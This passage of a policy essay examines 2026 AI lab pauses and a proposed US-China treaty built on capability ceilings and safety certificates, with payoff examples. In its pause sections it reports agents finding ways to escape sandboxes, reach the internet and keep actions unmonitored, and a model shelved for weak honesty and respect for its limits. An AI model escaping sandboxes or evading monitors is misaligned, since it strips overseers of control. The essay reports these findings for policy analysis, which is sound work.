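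In treaty terms, OpenAI granted itself a conditional certificate. The threshold led to real safeguards that users and rivals could see, which is more than its critics in 2023 expected from a voluntary policy. But it did not work as a ceiling, because the company could decide what evidence was enough and when to stop collecting it. Astra may well have been safe to release, but an unsafe model with similar test results would have passed the same way.

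### The September pause and the model OpenAI held back

OpenAI stopped again within three weeks. On 20 September, after a model in training reached the internet, it paused training and internal use of its most capable models. It then set teams of AI agents to attack its research environments. They found flaws that let agents escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to the company's account quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while evading its monitors. It fixed the flaws and restarted reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October.

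According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood reported on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

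During the pause, OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model's honesty and respect for its limits "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

The best evidence that OpenAI's review can block a model is that the company turned down a finished product, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT, shortly before its annual developer conference. But the decision concerned alignment, not the Critical threshold, and it applied only to release. OpenAI still planned to build later models from the same base, so the decision did not limit how capable its next model could be.

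### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next flagship model from November 2026 to January 2027, nine months after it had dropped its promise to pause. Amodei said the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. No incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

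Anthropic used the delay to work on safeguards. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. It found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It also began checking, before adopting major new training methods, whether they would make models harder to monitor.

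In the sceptical commentary *Same Song, New Ticker*, Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay happened. No outsider saw the original November date, and the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to start. It also kept releasing new models, in September and November. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause announced so publicly would probably produce a whistleblower.

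Some outside evidence suggests that the delay was real. Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market filing of 26 October, and the sceptical commentary accepts that some delay took place because a false statement there would carry legal risk. The same commentary notes that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, a longer delay than the one that made headlines in November, and that Amodei thought this had probably used up much of a lead of several months.

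| Period in 2026 | Company | What it held back | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | The Mythos model | Release |
| Two weeks after the Hugging Face incident | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models intended for release | Work resumed under stricter controls |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The run restarted |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Both resumed after security repairs |
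| From 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI cancelled it |
| November to January 2027 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next flagship model | Due to start in January, or later if safeguards fall short |

The companies ended or will end each of these delays on their own judgement. Written promises also seem to have little to do with whether a company stops. Anthropic's longest known delays ran almost entirely after it had removed its promise, and OpenAI's September pause followed an incident, not a capability threshold. Companies seem to stop when something frightens them or when they think a delay won't hurt them much, and a treaty could not rely on either.

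### What the companies say about rivals

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. They are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so on his figures the delay used up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. He also thinks Anthropic's example influences other companies more when it is in the lead, which gives the company a safety argument as well as a commercial one for staying there. He admits, however, that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

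Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, put illustrative numbers on this position. In his example, things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly and a 60% chance if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome, so even a company appalled by a 20% chance of disaster would have reason to continue. But a rival that trusts itself more than it trusts Anthropic can make the same calculation in its own favor, and both will continue. A shared slowdown could be better for both than either outcome in his example, but neither company can bring one about alone.

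OpenAI justified releasing Astra by the strength of its safeguards, not by its rival clause. Altman and Brockman wrote on 30 November that they were making "consequential safety decisions" without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards, and that the September pause had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage. They proposed shared limits that day as a remedy, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say who would check compliance.

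Both companies have cited competition as a reason for loosening their own rules and as a reason for wanting common ones. The two arguments are consistent, since a rule that makes a company fall behind when it acts alone may do little to its position when everyone obeys. They are also convenient, because a company can support a common rule for years without having to follow it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary slowdowns were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions, and thought the companies still lacked serious preventative controls.

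## What happens between states when one of them qualifies first?

The first company to get a certificate would have a lawful lead, and its government would share the advantage. A plain ban keeps everyone at the same level, and without a treaty any country may try to catch up. A ceiling with certification lets one country move ahead and makes it unlawful for the others to follow until they qualify too.

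### A payoff example

Suppose two states, A and B, have signed such a treaty. The table scores the situations that could follow, in made-up units.

| Situation | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay below the ceiling | 5 | 5 |
| A alone has a certified system, and B obeys the treaty | 9 | 1 |
| Both have certified systems | 7 | 7 |
| The treaty collapses and both race | 3 | 3 |

Now suppose A is about to qualify. B can respond in four ways:

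- It can obey, and score 1.
- It can leave the treaty, and score 3.
- It can rush its own application. If it has an even chance of getting a certificate soon enough to matter, it scores 4 on average. But a rushed system might cause a catastrophe that costs each state 100. If rushing adds a 0.5% chance of this, B's score falls to 3.5, which still beats leaving. If it adds more than 1%, leaving is better.
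- It can dispute the test and try to block A's certificate. If it succeeds, both states stay at 5.

Blocking A is B's best response by a wide margin, even if A's system is perfectly safe. B will want to use a veto if the voting rules give it one. Otherwise, it will rush or leave the treaty, depending on how dangerous it thinks rushing is. If B rushes, A faces the same added risk as B but has no say in whether B does so.

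A may therefore gain nothing by qualifying. If B leaves the treaty, A scores 3 rather than 9, which leaves it worse off than before it applied.

Whether B obeys the treaty depends on the scores. If B could never catch up with a certified system, leaving might be worth less than the 1 it gets by obeying, so B would stay. A state that expected to end up in B's position would hesitate to sign. Suppose it puts its chance of qualifying first at q. Signing is then worth 9q + (1 − q), or 1 + 8q, and refusing leads to a race worth 3, so the state should sign only if q is above 25%. If A and B agree about the odds, both will sign only when A's chance is between 25% and 75%.

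States are more willing to sign if they expect a long wait for the first certificate. A state with a 10% chance of qualifying first scores 5 until somebody has a certificate and expects to score 1.8 afterward. Signing is better than refusing if the wait takes up more than about 38% of the period the state cares about. Governments that expect a rival to qualify first will therefore find the treaty most attractive when they think the review is very hard to pass. A right to leave would also attract them, because they could benefit from the treaty until a rival qualified and then withdraw. The treaty might then last only until the first certificate.

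### Grounds for disputing the test

A government that wanted to block a certificate would have plausible arguments. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) notes that the United States and China still disagree about open-source models and export controls. Both issues affect who could pass a safety review. A review might require safeguards that users cannot remove, which would rule out models with published weights, a form in which Chinese companies release many of their best systems. It might also require constant monitoring, which takes computing power and so is a heavier burden for a country that cannot buy the best chips.

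The company that designs a test may have an advantage in passing it. OpenAI has proposed limits based on perplexity and monitorability, which it already measures in its own models. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI calls for standards that "accommodate different technical approaches", but somebody would still have to decide when two approaches were equally safe.

China might qualify first, perhaps with a less capable system that was easier to check. If the American government shared Amodei's fear of authoritarian states building powerful AI first, it would have as much reason to block a safe Chinese system as China would have to block a safe American one.

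### China and second place

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) and his co-author Simon Goldstein argue that China will not agree to a deal on pacing AI that puts it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" China's AI industry to get a deal that restrains both countries. The most obvious way to throttle the industry is to restrict its supply of chips. Eighteen months earlier, in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) had pursued a similar goal without this threat, calling international collaboration the rational American response to China's progress.

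In the payoff example, the threat of throttling works by lowering the value of refusing to sign. If throttling cut that value from 3 to 1.5, a state with only a 10% chance of qualifying first would sign, because signing is worth at least 1.8 to it. But the threat would have to remain credible after the signing, because China would again compare obeying with leaving once the United States had a certificate. If Washington had relaxed its chip controls as part of the deal, China might by then have enough chips that throttling would no longer deter it.

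The United States is already restricting chips without offering to stop in return for a deal. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the limits again, including on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said China was ordering few of the chips it may still buy because it was trying to build its own. He thought its chipmakers were probably many years behind. If he is wrong, the threat of chip restrictions will quickly lose force.

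Amodei wants chip controls for a different reason. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he would block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China because a secure American lead would give companies room to develop their models more carefully. Such a lead may make it easier for American companies to slow down, but Salib expects China to refuse a treaty written to preserve it.

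Salib's worry has a historical precedent. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each of battleships and similar large warships, and Japan 315,000. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. A ceiling on AI could have the same effect as a ratio for years if one country qualified long before another, even though the treaty would not specify one.

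### Remedies and their costs

The states could raise the ceiling for everyone when the first system passed, instead of issuing individual certificates. No country would then have a legal monopoly. But, as with a class certificate, evidence about one system would not show that the others were safe. Requiring the first company to share its safety methods would reduce this danger, but also the company's reward for qualifying.

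A gentler version would delay the first certificate, for example by a year. On Amodei's estimate of the American lead, a year might be enough for China to catch up. The delay would also mean a year without the system's benefits. It would need a fixed end, because if A had to wait until B also qualified, B could hold A back indefinitely by never applying.

Another remedy is for A to share its certified system. A could keep the weights on its own computers and let B's scientists, hospitals and companies use the system over the internet, which would bring both states closer to the 7 they would score if each had a certified system. But A could cut off access in a crisis, so B would not depend on the system for its defence. B could also train its own models on the system's answers, which is called distillation. Amodei wants stricter measures against distillation, but these would be hard to combine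 with generous access. If A handed over the weights instead, it could no longer cut B off, but B could remove the safeguards that had earned the certificate.

A could also pay B to stay. In the example, a payment slightly above 2 would be enough, and A would keep almost 7. But if B can block the certificate, it will demand at least 4, which leaves A with at most 5 and no reason to apply.

A joint laboratory would avoid the problem because its members would together own the only system above the ceiling, so no single state would qualify first. If the members were rivals, though, each country's scientists would learn how the system worked, and a member that left could start its own project with everything its scientists had learned. The members would also have to put the laboratory's chips somewhere both governments trusted and agree on what the system should work on. They could agree much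 more easily on designing medicines for everyone than on helping either side's military.

Equal quotas would give each state the same number of certificates, or the same amount of computing power to use above the ceiling. They would meet Salib's objection most directly, because neither country would be formally second. But the United States would have to give up a lead that its government regards as a security asset. Bessent said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Like any cap on certificates, quotas would also apply regardless of the evidence that a system is safe.

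Other states would want quotas too. Assuming the earlier error rates and one certification attempt per state, the chance that at least one certified system was dangerous would be about 2% if two states each held one certificate, and about 20% if twenty did.

### Whether a deal needs trust

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), a Harvard Kennedy School fellow who worked for years against money laundering, argues that the two countries can restrain themselves without trusting each other. Wagman reasons that restraint is rational only if each side is confident that the other is restrained too. Since perfect verification is impossible, Wagman thinks the aim should be to make cheating easy enough to detect, and the consequences serious enough, that complying is the better strategy.

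In the example, a state that secretly builds a system above the ceiling scores 9 if nobody notices, and 3 if the other side finds out and the treaty collapses. Obeying scores 5, so the state is better off obeying only if the chance of detection is above two in three. If the other states also imposed sanctions that lowered its score by another 4, any chance above 40% would be enough.

This approach deals with cheating, but a state that qualifies first has not cheated. Wagman's proposal partly avoids this problem because it has no certificates. The two governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models trying harder to manipulate their evaluations, or unusual increases in computing power. When the signs showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, both countries would slow or pause specified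 kinds of development. They would still have to agree on when to restart, and a country whose safeguards were ready first would want to restart first.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank, holds that a deal requires "mutual self-interest", not "mutual trust". It warns that key groups may not engage with pacing until Washington or Beijing treats it as at least possible.

Others doubt that China sees such a deal as in its interest. When a columnist raised American and Soviet cooperation on nuclear weapons with a counterpart in Beijing, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union", according to Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026). The remark suggests that at least some people in Beijing think arms control weakened the Soviet Union.

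The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* points out that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened both governments, which then signed two agreements within nine months. Chinese leaders have had no comparable experience. In 2024 the United States and China agreed that a human would always make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither side gave up much by doing so. China is far less likely to accept an agreement that constrains its AI development.

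Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow. VOA reported his view that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. A freeze at current levels would lock in the American lead, but a state that expects to catch up might accept a treaty that lets it qualify for a higher ceiling later through safety certification.

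### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The United States and China set up the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue during Xi's state visit in late September, but they have no agreed limits. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House expected it to meet by November. Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that the two sides would share testing methods and set up a direct channel for alerts about serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

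Trump and Xi met on 19 November, and the next day Bessent announced that they had reached an unwritten understanding about human involvement in military decisions. He said it would not affect the competition between the United States and China. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites Xinhua, China's state news agency, as saying that Xi wanted both countries to ensure that AI stays under human control.

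On 20 November Trump said that he and Xi would also establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Reports of the trip mention no separate session of the Dialogue, and neither government appears to have published a shared testing method. A shared method would help a future treaty, because rivals who had agreed on a test beforehand would have less room to dispute the result.

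The alert channel also needs more work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on which ones to share. The Tribune notes that the Cold War hotline worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like, and that AI incidents have no such shared definition. A treaty that automatically lowered its ceiling after a serious incident would need one too.

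The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is an agreement between Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, not between states. The Associated Press reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force. Amodei welcomed it but warned, according to InfoCom, that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments would be enough to put the public at risk.

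The proposal closest to a treaty with a ceiling came from other countries. "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" was launched around the United Nations General Assembly in September, and its first signatories were 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union. According to the Tribune, it calls for mandatory testing, outside review and the reporting of serious incidents between governments. The signatories also want the UN to consider a body, modelled loosely on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. Convening states is a much weaker response than prohibiting a system, but a body that can recognise when a system has crossed a threshold could later gain the power to forbid it.

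The United States, China, Britain, Japan, South Korea and India did not sign the Call. India has consistently argued that AI governance must not freeze the capability gap between countries. A frozen gap is the problem of second place for countries that might not qualify for decades. These countries would probably care more about access to certified systems than about which power got the first certificate.

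Britain wants the G20, which includes the United States, China and India, to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its summit in November 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails: people would be able to tell when AI was going wrong and step in, developers would disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts would check how developers managed those risks, and AI would serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The statement sets no capability ceiling. Britain also offers other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute, which could help states without their own testers judge a rival's system.

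The British institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If that is right, no country could honestly qualify at a high tier today. The US equivalent has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Burnham conceded that the world could not wait until the 2027 summit to act.

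| Initiative | Parties | Ceiling | Safety review |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | Two governments | None | None, though Bessent promised shared testing methods |
| White House Accord | Trump and six companies | None | An external auditor, with no legal power to stop a system |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Leaders of 20 countries and the EU | None, but crossing a threshold could trigger a meeting of states | Proposed: mandatory testing and outside review |
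| Manchester Compact | Proposed for the G20 | None | Proposed: independent checks on developers |
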